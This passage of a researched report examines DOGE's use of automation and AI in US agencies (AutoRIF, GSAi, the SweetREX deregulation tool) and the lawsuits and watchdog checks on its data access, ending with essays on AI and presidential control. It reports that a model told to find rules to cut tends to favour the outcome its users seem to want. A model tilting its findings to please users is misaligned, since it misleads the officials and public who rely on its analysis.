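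The main risk is inaccurate data. If a personnel file has the wrong starting date or omits military service, the program will rank that employee wrongly and may push someone else off the list. According to Raw Story, a former government human resources official told Wired that OPM's guidance therefore requires staff to confirm the data by hand and lets employees examine the register. Those requirements still apply if the software gets faster, though Raw Story suggested that DOGE's access to the program could remove the need for manual work.

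AutoRIF is still relevant to presidential control because a big layoff used to require many human resources specialists, and the time they needed limited, in practice, how quickly a president could shrink an agency. Automating their work can weaken that limit as much with a spreadsheet formula as with a language model.

### Plans for AI to do employees' work

Before the 2024 election, Musk suggested that AI could replace government workers, according to a single unnamed source with direct knowledge of his remarks. The idea was to build an extremely powerful system from the government's own data that could "do the work". This account appears in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Musk’s DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say* (2025), a longer version of the Reuters story about the EPA.

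Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran the technology arm of the General Services Administration (GSA), told its staff in February 2025 that the agency would pursue an "AI-first strategy". Wired reported that he wanted to offer every agency AI coding agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with several steps, such as finding a fault in a program, rewriting the faulty part and testing it. Shedd also thought that AI could automate much of the government's financial work. When he described these plans, the administration was already urging employees to leave.

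GSA's employees received a chatbot called GSAi that March. Wired reported that it had 1,500 users. It ran on several models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude and one of Meta's Llama. Fortune (2025) reported that an internal memo suggested using it to draft emails, prepare talking points, summarise text and write code. One employee called it "about as good as an intern" and found its answers generic.

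GSA also forbade users to enter personal information or any nonpublic federal information, including their own work products. The precaution was sensible, but it ruled out most of the documents a federal employee handles. A contracting officer could ask the chatbot for a template letter, but only without entering the contract the letter was about. These limits meant the tool could save employees some typing but could not take over the job of a colleague who had left.

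Kupor described a more modest role for AI at OPM, which he expected to lose about 1,000 positions during 2025. He told FedScoop that "in an AI-first world" the employees who write regulations and policy should benefit greatly from AI that summarises documents and helps with research. This would make the remaining employees faster, but he did not claim that AI had taken over the work of those who left. He was also trying to recruit people with technical skills. In *AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security in September 2025, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders found few successful examples of automation and few savings.

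The tools improved quickly after that. In August 2025 GSA opened USAi, a platform that offers agencies chatbots and other tools built on several companies' models. It also negotiated prices of about a dollar per agency for a year's use of some leading commercial products. Health and Human Services gave ChatGPT to its whole staff in September. General-purpose chatbots have since become ordinary office software in much of the government. Employees now have better assistants than GSAi, but the wide use of these tools is not evidence that agencies can do without the people who left.

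### A plan to delete half of all regulations

A regulation is a legally binding rule that an agency makes under a law passed by Congress. To repeal one, the agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, consider the important ones and explain its final decision. A court can strike down the repeal if the agency skips a step or gives poor reasons. The process can take years, and most of the work is reading and writing.

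In Executive Order 14219, one of the February 2025 orders that widened DOGE's work, Trump gave agencies 60 days to identify regulations that were unlawful or too burdensome. Many missed the deadline, and DOGE then offered them its "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". Public Citizen's *WaPo* includes an extract from a DOGE presentation dated 1 July 2025, which The Washington Post obtained. In it, DOGE proposed to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate about 100,000 by January 2026, a year after Trump's inauguration. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* reported that agencies were to complete their own lists by 1 September, which DOGE said would take under four weeks.

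DOGE announced the size of the cut before most agencies had reviewed their rules. A White House spokesperson said only that the administration was exploring "all options", according to E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was one of the first agencies to try the software. Its version was called SweetREX, after the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet, and DOGE's slides introduced it as an "AI solution for regulation extermination". HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) contains the slides and the instructions for reviewers, which Democracy Forward obtained through freedom of information requests.

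### How SweetREX reads a rule

The program collects HUD's regulations and puts each section in its own row of a spreadsheet. It uses the House of Representatives' online edition of federal law to fetch the statutes that each section cites as its legal authority. It then sends the section and the statutes to a language model, with more than 8,000 words of instructions on what to look for. The model marks whether the section is required by statute, recommends keeping or deleting all or part of it, and gives a reason.

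Suppose a statute requires HUD to make sure that subsidised flats are safe, and a regulation requires landlords to keep their inspection records for three years. Many real regulations have this form. Because the statute does not mention records, the model may well classify the section as not required by it. That could be correct and still be a bad reason to delete the rule, because an inspector may need the records to find out whether the landlord checked the wiring. Congress often sets a goal and leaves the agency to work out the details, so a rule can be lawful and useful even though no statute specifically requires it.

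DOGE gave the model nine criteria for finding rules to cut. The criteria covered several kinds of question, and DOGE said they came from Trump's order and *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. In that 2024 case, the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means and may not simply defer to the agency's reading.

| What the model looks for | What a good answer needs |
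|---|---|
| No clear basis in the statute, or a conflict with the Constitution | The statute, court decisions and legal judgement |
| Costs to private parties that seem to outweigh the public benefits | Evidence about costs and benefits |
| Harm to innovation, economic development or small businesses | Evidence about firms and markets |
| Mere repetition of the statute | A close comparison of two texts |
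| Different treatment of people by race | The rule's wording and its purpose |

A language model is well suited to spotting repetition but much less able to weigh costs against benefits here, because the slide on the model's inputs lists only statutory material. DOGE promised a basic economic analysis with the draft documents and a more complex one later, but the model was already applying these criteria when it recommended deletions. In the example, it could easily describe record-keeping as a burden on landlords without knowing how many fires or injuries the inspections prevent.

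In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee said that the *Loper Bright* decision describes only vaguely how Congress can delegate authority, and that a language model could not make reasoned judgements about it. "Could not" may be too strong, given how fast models have improved at legal work. But lawyers themselves disagree about the decision, and a yes or no in a spreadsheet leaves out that disagreement. HUD withheld the contents of a slide titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", which might have shown how strongly DOGE had pushed the model towards deletion.

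### From the spreadsheet to a final rule

HUD's employees then go through the rows and choose "agree", "disagree" or "exclude". DOGE told them to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case". An employee who wants to keep a section that the model would delete has to write about three or four sentences explaining why it is essential, while deleting a section that the model would keep takes about one sentence of explanation. Accepting the model's recommendation and reasoning requires no explanation.

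An employee with hundreds of rows to review has an incentive to agree. At the humanities endowment, DOGE staff had similarly presumed that grants should be cancelled unless someone made a case for them. SweetREX at least gave employees a place to object and let them exclude rules with procedural problems, such as those an agency had negotiated with the affected parties. DOGE also let reviewers ask for a rewrite when deletion would not work, though only as "a last resort".

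The sample entries in HUD's guide include penalties for selling too much sugar, which have nothing to do with housing. DOGE evidently prepared the guide for several agencies and brought it to HUD without changing the examples.

Once the reviewers finish, the program uses their choices and explanations to draft legal documents. It marks the deletions in the regulation and writes notices for proposed rules and direct final rules. A proposed rule is open to public comment before the regulation changes. A direct final rule takes effect without a separate proposal unless someone files a significant objection. DOGE told reviewers to use this faster route only for changes unlikely to cause controversy. HUD's attorneys edit the drafts and send them to the White House office that reviews regulations.

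SweetREX groups public comments that make similar arguments and summarises each group. Employees choose which arguments the final rule should address, and the program drafts the rule within minutes. Grouping works well when thousands of people send the same letter. It is riskier for a single comment from, say, a fire engineer who has noticed that deleting one section would make another meaningless. If the program groups that comment with general ones about safety, nobody may read it, and the agency could lose in court for ignoring it.

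The released documents cover regulations and the notices that go with them. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) describes the plan as also extending to new federal statutes, which only Congress can pass.

### Ninety-three percent less work

DOGE claimed that SweetREX would cut the labour by 93 percent and increase an agency's output fifteenfold. Both figures match a drop from 36 hours to 2.4 for each section of a regulation, covering legal research, drafting, comments and the final rule. FedScoop describes the 36 hours as the time needed to review comments alone, but in the slides that step seems to take only ten hours, which the tool would cut to twelve minutes.

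The starting figure of ten hours is hard to believe, since DOGE applied it to rules with more than 100,000 comments, which leaves about a third of a second per comment. The slides count hours per section, so a longer rule would get more time, but even a rule with twenty sections would allow only seven seconds per comment. The former Labor Department employee called DOGE's assumptions "wildly incorrect" and said that this stage often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to finish quickly. If the old process takes longer than DOGE assumed, the possible time saving is larger. But DOGE evidently did not know how long the work takes, which is a reason to doubt its estimate of how little checking the drafts would need.

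No one has published an error rate for the tool to compare with its claimed savings. In its slides, DOGE advertises that the tool counts the words it eliminates and assures agencies that its findings will "protect you in court", but reports no test of whether the findings were correct. One employee at an agency that tried the tool said it had made several errors, according to The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations*. A HUD lawyer could have estimated the error rate by reviewing a few hundred sections without seeing the tool's answers, then comparing the results.

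A source familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that models tend to adopt the outcome their users seem to prefer, so a model prompted to find rules to cut will find more of them. Schneier and Sanders think AI could help modernise old laws without favouring one party, and they note that Ireland has carried out a neutral revision of this kind with human staff. DOGE's project, by contrast, had a target of cutting 50 percent of rules, and its users had to justify keeping any rule.

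### Human review, and what agencies have repealed

On paper, SweetREX requires a good deal of human review. A policy employee responds to each recommendation, and the policy group's leaders and lead lawyer sign off. Attorneys then rewrite the notices before the White House sees them. DOGE repeated in its slides that agency staff "make all the decisions". This is more protection than the humanities grants had, and rulemaking law adds public comments and the possibility of a lawsuit.

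The reviewers may not have had time to use it. By July 2025 HUD had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. That is more than 100 sections per working day, though several people may have shared the work. The Daily Beast mistakenly reported these decisions as 1,083 deleted regulations. Some of the decisions may have been to keep a section, and a decision to delete one only begins the legal process of repeal.

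No HUD repeal is publicly known to have come from the tool. FedScoop's source, speaking in 2026, could not tell from the documents whether HUD had written or rescinded any rules on SweetREX's recommendations. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had deployed the software, which is not listed in the department's public inventory of its AI uses. According to The Washington Post, DOGE said in a July 2025 presentation that the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders. The presentation was a sales pitch, and its claim about who wrote the documents does not establish who chose the rules.

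The January 2026 deadline passed without any public sign that agencies had come close to eliminating 100,000 regulations. Agencies have repealed many rules under Trump, but a tenant or landlord who wants to challenge a repeal cannot tell from the Federal Register notice whether an AI model recommended it or drafted the agency's reasons.

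## What courts, watchdogs and employees were able to stop

DOGE moved quickly, and people who objected to its work could rarely act until they knew about it. Judges cut off its teams' access to records at Treasury, Social Security and OPM, but only after the teams had been in the systems for between eleven days and five months. Employees could object within hours, but their superiors could overrule or remove them. Inspectors general and GAO were the last to act, and nothing they did is known to have ended anyone's access.

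### What the judges had to decide

Most of the lawsuits over access relied on the Privacy Act. The Act lets individuals sue for damages when an agency violates it intentionally or wilfully, but gives them no general right to a court order stopping a disclosure. The plaintiffs therefore asked for such orders under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. The judge in the OPM case accepted this approach, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents the plaintiffs.

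A plaintiff needs standing to sue, which means a concrete injury that a court can remedy. Suppose a DOGE engineer opens a retired nurse's disability file, reads about her depression, tells nobody and changes nothing. The nurse has lost no money. Her lawyers would compare the reading to intrusion upon seclusion, a common-law wrong under which someone who secretly reads a neighbour's letters can be liable even without telling anyone what they say. Judge Cote took this view in the OPM case, writing that "the intrusion and not the misuse of the data" breaks the law, Privacy Daily reported.

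The nurse usually can't prove that anyone opened her file, though, only that someone was able to. In April 2025, Judge G. Steven Agee of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, criticised a lower court for requiring "nothing more than abstract access to personal information" as proof of injury, according to The Jackpot's *Appeals Court Restores DOGE Access to Sensitive Information at US Agencies*. His objection has merit, since courts do not normally hear complaints about things that might have happened. But the agency controls the logs that would show who opened what, so his standard makes it very hard to sue before the damage is done.

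Judges also disagreed about whether DOGE's people needed the records. The government argued that modernising an agency's computer systems requires broad access to them, and a Fourth Circuit panel found this plausible in August 2025. Cote pointed out that earlier modernisation projects had managed without the personal records. Other cases depended on who employed DOGE's people, because the Privacy Act's exception covers only an agency's own staff. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* (2026) reports that Judge John Bates, in a case about the departments of Labor and Health and Human Services, ruled that their employment status was still a genuine dispute of fact.

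Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026) reported that Judge Kollar-Kotelly ruled against two unions and an advocacy group in March 2026. She agreed that they had standing to challenge DOGE's access to Treasury's payment data, but they lost because they had not challenged a "final agency action". The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review settled decisions with legal consequences, but not an agency's everyday operations. An agency that grants accounts one at a time, without a written policy, may never make a decision that courts can review under the Act.

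### Treasury: an order within a day

New York and 18 other states sued on 7 February 2025, and Judge Paul Engelmayer issued an emergency order the next day. He limited access to the payment records to career staff of the payments bureau who needed them and had passed the required checks and training. He also ordered anyone who lost access to destroy any copies. Three days later Judge Vargas loosened the order so that Senate-confirmed Treasury officials could see the data, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*.

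On 21 February, Vargas replaced the emergency order with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while a case continues. She thought the states were unlikely to win under the Privacy Act, because Congress wrote it to protect individuals, not state governments. They succeeded on a narrower argument, that Treasury had carelessly rushed to give the DOGE team access. The states had a stake in this because the payment systems held their bank details.

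Vargas refused the states' request to also stop the team from developing ways to halt payments, the work on foreign aid that had alarmed David Lebryk. She called the request "broad and sweeping" and limited her order to the threat to the states' bank information, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Vargas Grants Preliminary Injunction Limiting DOGE Access to U.S. Treasury Systems*. Treasury's leaders could therefore still have career staff search for payments to stop.

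Treasury then met the judge's conditions. In April she allowed one new team member, Ryan Wunderly, into the systems after the department showed that it had vetted and trained him. The states did not oppose access for the next group because Treasury had shown the same for its members, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). From late May, Treasury could add people without asking her, as long as it followed the same procedures.

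The government appealed in July 2025. Eight months later, the states told the appeals court that DOGE had disbanded and the appeal was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide (*Brief for State Appellees* (2026)). Vargas dismissed the whole case on 23 September 2026. She found the claims about access moot and said the states had not alleged that they lost any federal funding, according to Law360's *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit*. Fox News presented the dismissal as a setback for New York's attorney general (DiMella, 2026, *Biden-appointed judge hands Letitia James setback in latest Trump legal clash*), and it was one, because the states never got a final ruling on whether the access had been legal. But the emergency order was the fastest action any court took on DOGE's access, and it had a lasting effect, because Treasury afterwards had to train and vet people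 before giving them access.

### Personnel records: a clear ruling after 21 months

The case against OPM ended differently, with an order blocking DOGE's access to the personnel systems. Unions and individual workers sued on 11 February 2025, three weeks after that access began. Judge Cote ruled on 9 June that they would probably win, and she issued the order on 20 June, five months after DOGE gained access. The government did not appeal.

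OPM removed the remaining access and wrote stricter rules, then argued that the case was moot. Cote disagreed in December 2025. She reasoned that OPM could drop the new rules once the case ended, and that the dispute was about whether the agency had broken the law "in spite of its procedures", Bloomberg Government reported. She refused to let the unions seek more documents and testimony through discovery. In April 2026 she ordered the government to refile records with the names of 16 DOGE agents visible, because the names were all already public, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Workers Must Be Named in Data Access Lawsuit, Judge Orders* (2026).

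In her final ruling on the law, on 20 October 2026, Cote held that OPM had violated two parts of the Privacy Act, one limiting disclosure and the other requiring agencies to keep records secure. She found nothing in the record to show that modernisation had prompted the "sweeping and expedited access", according to EFF's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026). Twenty people had received administrator-level permissions without completing the required privacy training, according to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026). Cote wrote that the government's lawyers "barely defend its legality" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Judge*).

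Cote ruled for the government on one point, rejecting the claim that DOGE itself had acted entirely outside its legal powers, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). She has not yet decided what OPM must do. The plaintiffs want any copies of the data deleted, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). The government says that nobody from DOGE still has access and that OPM found no evidence of anyone extracting the data or sharing it improperly. The plaintiffs' lawyers agree that OPM has withdrawn DOGE's access, so Rogelberg's statement that DOGE agents have had access since September 2025 appears to be a mistake.

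For a while, lawsuits in Maryland and New York over DOGE's access to the same personnel records at OPM had opposite results. In March 2025, in a case brought by unions and veterans, Judge Deborah Boardman in Maryland barred DOGE affiliates from personal data at Treasury, the Education Department and OPM. The Fourth Circuit suspended her order two weeks later and overturned it in August, citing the Supreme Court's decision on Social Security data (Sandiford, *Federal appeals court gives DOGE access to sensitive data at several agencies*, 2025). It refused to reconsider in spring 2026 (Mealey's, *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied*, 2026). DOGE affiliates remained barred from the OPM records only because other plaintiffs had also sued in New York.

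### Social Security and the Supreme Court's stay

The public employees' union AFSCME and two other groups, together representing about seven million people, sued the Social Security Administration in February 2025. On 20 March, Judge Hollander issued an emergency order, and four days later the DOGE team lost most of its access, which had lasted about five weeks. In April she issued a preliminary injunction that let staff use only anonymised data, with limited exceptions, and only after training and vetting, according to MeriTalk.

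On 30 April, the full Fourth Circuit refused to suspend that injunction. Judge Robert King wrote that DOGE's access had exceeded what the agency gave "all but the few most experienced and trusted SSA employees", according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025). The government then went to the Supreme Court.

On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court granted a stay, suspending the lower court's order while the appeal continued and letting Social Security give the DOGE team access to the records for its work. In a short, unsigned order, the justices listed the usual considerations for a stay, including whether the government was likely to win and who would suffer more from waiting, but did not explain how they had weighed them. They did not rule that the access was lawful or that DOGE needed the records. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined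 by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented, arguing that the government had not shown that waiting would harm it. Justice Elena Kagan would also have refused the stay.

In practice, the stay settled the matter for as long as DOGE existed. Within four days, a DOGE engineer asked for the cloud environment that would hold the copied Social Security database. Cote ruled differently on the OPM records three days after the stay. In July 2025, in an unrelated case, the Supreme Court told lower courts that its interim orders should guide them in similar disputes, even though such orders are not final rulings on the law.

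The full Fourth Circuit overturned Hollander's injunction on 10 April 2026. By then the government had admitted that many of its statements to her were wrong. The majority called these admissions "alarming" but decided the appeal on the evidence Hollander had when she issued the injunction (Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data*, 2026). On that evidence, the court found the plaintiffs had not shown they would probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair (Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal*, 2026).

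King dissented in part, writing that the agency had given the judge "patently false information" and that courts should no longer give the government the benefit of the doubt. Appeals courts normally stick to the original evidence, but here that rule helped the agency, whose own errors had made the evidence wrong. The case returned to Hollander, who can consider the new facts. The plaintiffs' lawyers plan to use discovery to find out what happened to the data.

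Hollander's restrictions were in force for eleven weeks, but they did less than their wording suggests. She relied on the agency to report whether it was complying, and team members kept some access that it had told her was gone. The restrictions also limited only who could see the records, so they didn't cover what the agency did with them. In April 2025, while the restrictions were in force, the agency recorded 6,231 living immigrants as dead.

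### The dispute over DOGE's own records

The Supreme Court issued a second order about DOGE on 6 June 2025. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, had asked for DOGE's documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act covers agencies, including some White House offices, but not offices that only advise the president. To find out whether the Act covered DOGE, a trial judge had ordered it to hand over documents, answer questions and let the group's lawyers question Amy Gleason under oath.

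The Supreme Court, with three justices dissenting, halted the disclosure order and told the appeals court to narrow it. The majority objected in particular to making the government reveal what DOGE had recommended to agencies and whether the agencies had followed the advice. It said courts should be cautious about probing the executive branch's internal communications.

The Supreme Court left open whether DOGE was an agency, so accounts that say it exempted DOGE from disclosure overstate the ruling. But the justices made it much harder to establish that DOGE was one, because the group seeking disclosure could no longer demand evidence of how often agencies followed DOGE's recommendations. If agencies had followed nearly every one, the group could have argued that DOGE was really giving orders. The delay also helped DOGE, which had an end date.

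### Inspectors general and the auditors of Congress

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. They included the inspectors at Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, Education and Labor, all of which soon had DOGE teams. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for such a dismissal, and Trump gave neither. Supporters of the unitary executive theory would argue that the president must be free to remove officials who work under him. Ronald Reagan set a partial precedent in 1981 when he removed the inspectors general he inherited, though he later rehired several.

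Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because he could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later. Trump had also dismissed USAID's inspector general on 11 February, the day after that office warned that the staff cuts and spending freeze had made it difficult to monitor $8.2 billion in aid.

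The inspectors' offices stayed open under acting heads, so the dismissals did not end oversight. No one can know what the dismissed inspectors would have found, but the offices' record on DOGE is thin. Social Security's inspector general did not pursue the false death records, and the labour board's inquiry into Daniel Berulis's complaint was still open after more than a year. No inspector general is publicly known to have stopped a DOGE team from using a system.

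GAO was safer from dismissal because it belongs to Congress, but it can only investigate and recommend. It published its findings on DOGE's staffing, savings and access to data in 2026, after most of the people concerned had left. Some agencies had withheld information its auditors asked for. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but it hardly ever has. In its best-known lawsuit, over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a judge ruled in 2002 that it had no standing.

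### Employees who refused, resigned or reported

Refusing an order was the quickest check, but it usually lasted the shortest time. Lebryk's refusal at Treasury lasted days, and at Social Security, career officials' questions about DOGE's access delayed it for about a day. According to the Associated Press, the USAID security officers who turned DOGE's people away were on leave by that evening. In each case, a superior could give the decision to someone else.

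The best result came from Jeremiah Schofield's team at Social Security, which refused to use Homeland Security's list of 2.7 million names. A few weeks earlier, the agency had overridden the same office's refusal to use a first, much shorter list. It is not known why the agency let the second refusal stand. The staff had sampled the list and found mostly citizens and lawful residents, which may have been the reason. An order to declare citizens dead would also have angered millions of people with a right to sue.

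Resignations brought publicity but seem to have stopped very little. On 25 February 2025, 21 engineers, designers and other staff of the old US Digital Service resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to damage government systems or put Americans' data at risk. DOGE lost people who knew how those systems worked, but it carried on. A resignation can even help the people it is aimed at by opening a post, as when Tom Krause took over Lebryk's duties within two weeks of Lebryk's departure.

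Leaks were fast but less reliable. Wired's story about Marko Elez appeared within a week of his getting the laptop, and the states sued three days later. According to the later sworn account, the story exaggerated his access. But without such reports, the states would have had little to put in a complaint.

Formal complaints took much longer and contained far better evidence. Charles Borges reported the copying of the Social Security database about two months after the agency approved it, and he attached emails and risk assessments. Schofield's disclosure about the death records came the year after the events. Neither disclosure is known to have reversed anything. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, so the Democrats who took up the complaints could write letters but could not issue subpoenas on their own.

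Dismissals also disrupted the official channels for employees' complaints. Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel in February 2025. A judge reinstated him for a few weeks, until an appeals court let the dismissal take effect. The Merit Systems Protection Board could not decide employees' appeals for several months of 2025 because Trump had dismissed one of its members and it no longer had a quorum.

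### The email that agencies told staff not to answer

The most effective resistance inside the government came from Trump's own appointees. In February 2025, Musk threatened employees who ignored OPM's "five things" email. Within hours, FBI director Kash Patel told his staff to hold off on replying and wrote that the FBI would review its own employees. The State Department and the Pentagon sent similar instructions that weekend, as did Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, whose staff do mostly classified work.

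The threat lasted two days, until OPM made replies voluntary. Musk could not easily punish Patel or Gabbard, who ran their own agencies and answered to the president. A career manager who sent the same instruction alone might well have been put on leave.

The appointees resisted the threat more than the request. OPM sent the request again at the end of the month, and the Pentagon ordered its civilian staff to answer in early March. The appointees were defending their authority over their own staff, and none of them is known to have objected in the same way to DOGE's access to data.

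### How quickly each check worked

| Check | What it achieved | Delay | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury lawsuit | Barred the DOGE team from payment records; training and vetting followed | 11 days after the team's first access | Eased from April 2025; dismissed September 2026 |
| OPM lawsuit | Blocked access; final ruling that OPM broke the law | 5 months to block it, 21 to the ruling | Access still withdrawn; remedy undecided |
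| Social Security lawsuit | Cut off most of the team's access | About 5 weeks | 11 weeks, until the Supreme Court's stay |
| Humanities grants lawsuit | Ruling that the cancellations were unconstitutional | 13 months | Under appeal |
| Inspectors general | Opened inquiries; no access known to have ended | Months to over a year | Some inquiries still open |
| GAO | Published counts and gaps in the record | About a year or more | Not applicable |
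| Refusals by career staff | Mostly short delays; stopped or delayed the list of 2.7 million | Hours or days | Usually days; the large list was still unused in October 2025 |
| Resignations | Publicity | Days or weeks | Little practical effect |
| Leaks and formal complaints | Evidence for lawsuits and inquiries | Days for leaks, months for complaints | No known reversal |
| Agency heads' refusal to answer the email | Ended the threat to treat silence as resignation | 2 days | Permanent, though the requests continued |

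The delays matter more for data than for grants. A court can restore a grant and the money owed even a year late, but it can't make someone forget a file, and it can order a copied database deleted only if somebody knows where the copies are. The useful checks on data access were therefore the ones that worked before it began, mostly career officials asking what the access was for.

### Where the evidence came from

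Nearly everything known about what DOGE did inside the agencies came from agency employees or litigation. Treasury officials described Elez's access under oath because the states had sued. The government corrected its account of Social Security because its lawyers have a duty to correct false statements made to a court. The ChatGPT spreadsheet came out of the humanities lawsuit, and the instructions for HUD's deregulation tool came from a freedom of information request. ProPublica had the code and contract list for the Veterans Affairs tool, and its developer was willing to explain how it worked. DOGE published a running total of its savings, but GAO found it unreliable.

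There are therefore detailed sworn statements about the agencies where somebody sued or spoke out, but very little evidence about the Education Department's use of AI or the alleged monitoring at the EPA. That could be because little happened there, or because nobody with documents came forward.

Few sources of new evidence remain. The Treasury case is over, but the one before Hollander continues, and Cote still has to decide what to do about any copies of the OPM data. Federal employees are also pursuing a proposed class action over the sharing of their personal information with DOGE. A judge in Washington again allowed that suit to proceed in August 2026, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

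## How writers used DOGE to warn about AI and presidential control

Career officials could delay some of DOGE's work because people still had to carry it out. Several writers asked what would happen if AI could do it instead. Two essays appeared on 9 and 10 February 2025, when DOGE was three weeks old and its staff had not yet written the Veterans Affairs contract tool or put humanities grants into ChatGPT. Both essays are forecasts, based mainly on press reports about DOGE's access and plans. A law professor's lecture in October drew on more evidence. The writers all feared that AI would free a president from depending on officials, but they disagreed about how this would happen and whether the AI would have to work for it to happen.

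### Salvaggio: AI as an excuse for removing officials

In *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (2025), Eryk Salvaggio called AI "a technology for manufacturing excuses". A politician who wants to abolish an office of benefits examiners normally has to explain why the country can do without them. If the politician says AI can do their work, people start discussing how the software would operate and stop asking whether the examiners should go.

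On this account, the software only has to pass for "a plausible competitor to human decision-making" until the officials have left. The agency then loses their knowledge of how to run it, and whoever controls the replacement can give it a new purpose by rewriting the system prompt. If the system later breaks down, its makers benefit again, because only they can repair it. Salvaggio expected a failure of this kind, perhaps a data breach caused by badly written code, and thought politicians of both parties would respond by investing more in AI.

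He used the word "coup" because he thought Congress would lose its control of public spending. Congress settles budgets by arguing and voting. When a program lists the grants to cut, the choices are just as political, but they look like technical findings. He believed the first sign of a completed coup would be that an automated system had taken over Congress's oversight of spending.

The canceled humanities grants are a strong example of AI being used as an excuse. Two DOGE staff members had largely decided to cancel them, and ChatGPT supplied a one-sentence justification for each. There is much less evidence that the promise of AI led agencies to push officials out, since no agency is known to have dismissed people because a model was available to make their decisions.

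Talk of automation may have worked against DOGE. According to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, employees who might have welcomed AI tools saw them as a threat to their jobs. Salvaggio had allowed for something like this when he wrote that much of his forecast assumed a passive public, a compliant bureaucracy and a Congress that did nothing.

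His claim that automated government was bound to fail has held up less well. He thought no AI system was suited to governing, but models have since become much better at reading documents and reasoning about them, and the national crisis he predicted has not happened. He also warned readers not to base their case on the technology's limits, because companies would keep promising more, and he wanted them to ask who controlled the system. That advice has held up better, since competent software gives a leader a real reason to replace officials, not only an excuse.

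### Schneier and Sanders: changing a whole agency with one instruction

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders were more worried about AI that works. In their Atlantic article *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025), they called making government more efficient a worthy use of AI and noted that the Biden administration had disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications in development. But they thought the idea of replacing civil servants with AI agents was new.

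These writers compared the civil service to ballast. An executive order often has no real effect until public servants change what they do, and there are many public servants, most of whom stay in their jobs longer than the president. Laws also leave room for judgement, and because thousands of people exercise it, no single person can easily direct it all.

Suppose a president wants a benefits agency to reject more claims for back pain. Today the agency has to write new guidance, get it past its lawyers and train its examiners. Some examiners will apply the guidance narrowly, others will ask whether the statute permits it, and any of them can show it to a reporter. If a model decides the claims, one person with access to its prompt can add "Reject back pain unless a scan shows damage", and the new rule will immediately apply to every claim the model processes. Schneier and Sanders gave similar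 examples, including an immigration agency that changes whom it investigates and a regulator that starts or stops looking at a particular company.

Some writers suggested that Trump's purge of the civil service might be the last time a president needed to replace people to change what the government does, because future presidents could change the instructions given to AI systems instead.

The Veterans Affairs tool was a small example of this, since Sahil Lavingia apparently made it more likely to flag contracts by adding a few rules to its prompt. But employees still made the final decisions, and the prompt was a written record of the bias, which human judgement usually doesn't leave. The record helped the public only because ProPublica obtained it.

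Schneier and Sanders also pointed out that the president might not be the only person in control. A few companies decide how the leading models behave, and they could change a model's biases without anyone in government noticing. Those companies have reasons to please political leaders and are vulnerable to pressure from them. Musk, who owned one of them, was working in the White House at the time.

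By September 2025, the two had concluded that Musk's vision of AI in government was more about consolidating power than helping the public. But in their essay on Schneier on Security, they blamed the aims of the people in charge rather than AI itself. A different administration could have used AI to translate government services, do the first reading of documents in disability claims, or help immigration judges with routine work. It could also have published an account of each use, as Canada does. They urged the American left not to reject the technology along with the companies that sell it, which they thought would be "unilateral disarmament".

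The September essay conflicts slightly with the February one, because if AI makes an agency easy to redirect, a president with good aims who automates it will hand the same controls to the next president. The two essays are compatible if the risk depends on which tasks the government automates. An examiner still decides the claim when AI only translates a claimant's form, but when a model grants or denies the claim, whoever writes its prompt controls the decision. Most of the good uses the writers listed are of the safer kind. The exception is their hope for faster eligibility decisions, where a preliminary review can easily become the real decision if the examiner has no time to question it.

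### Rozenshtein: a model of the president's preferences

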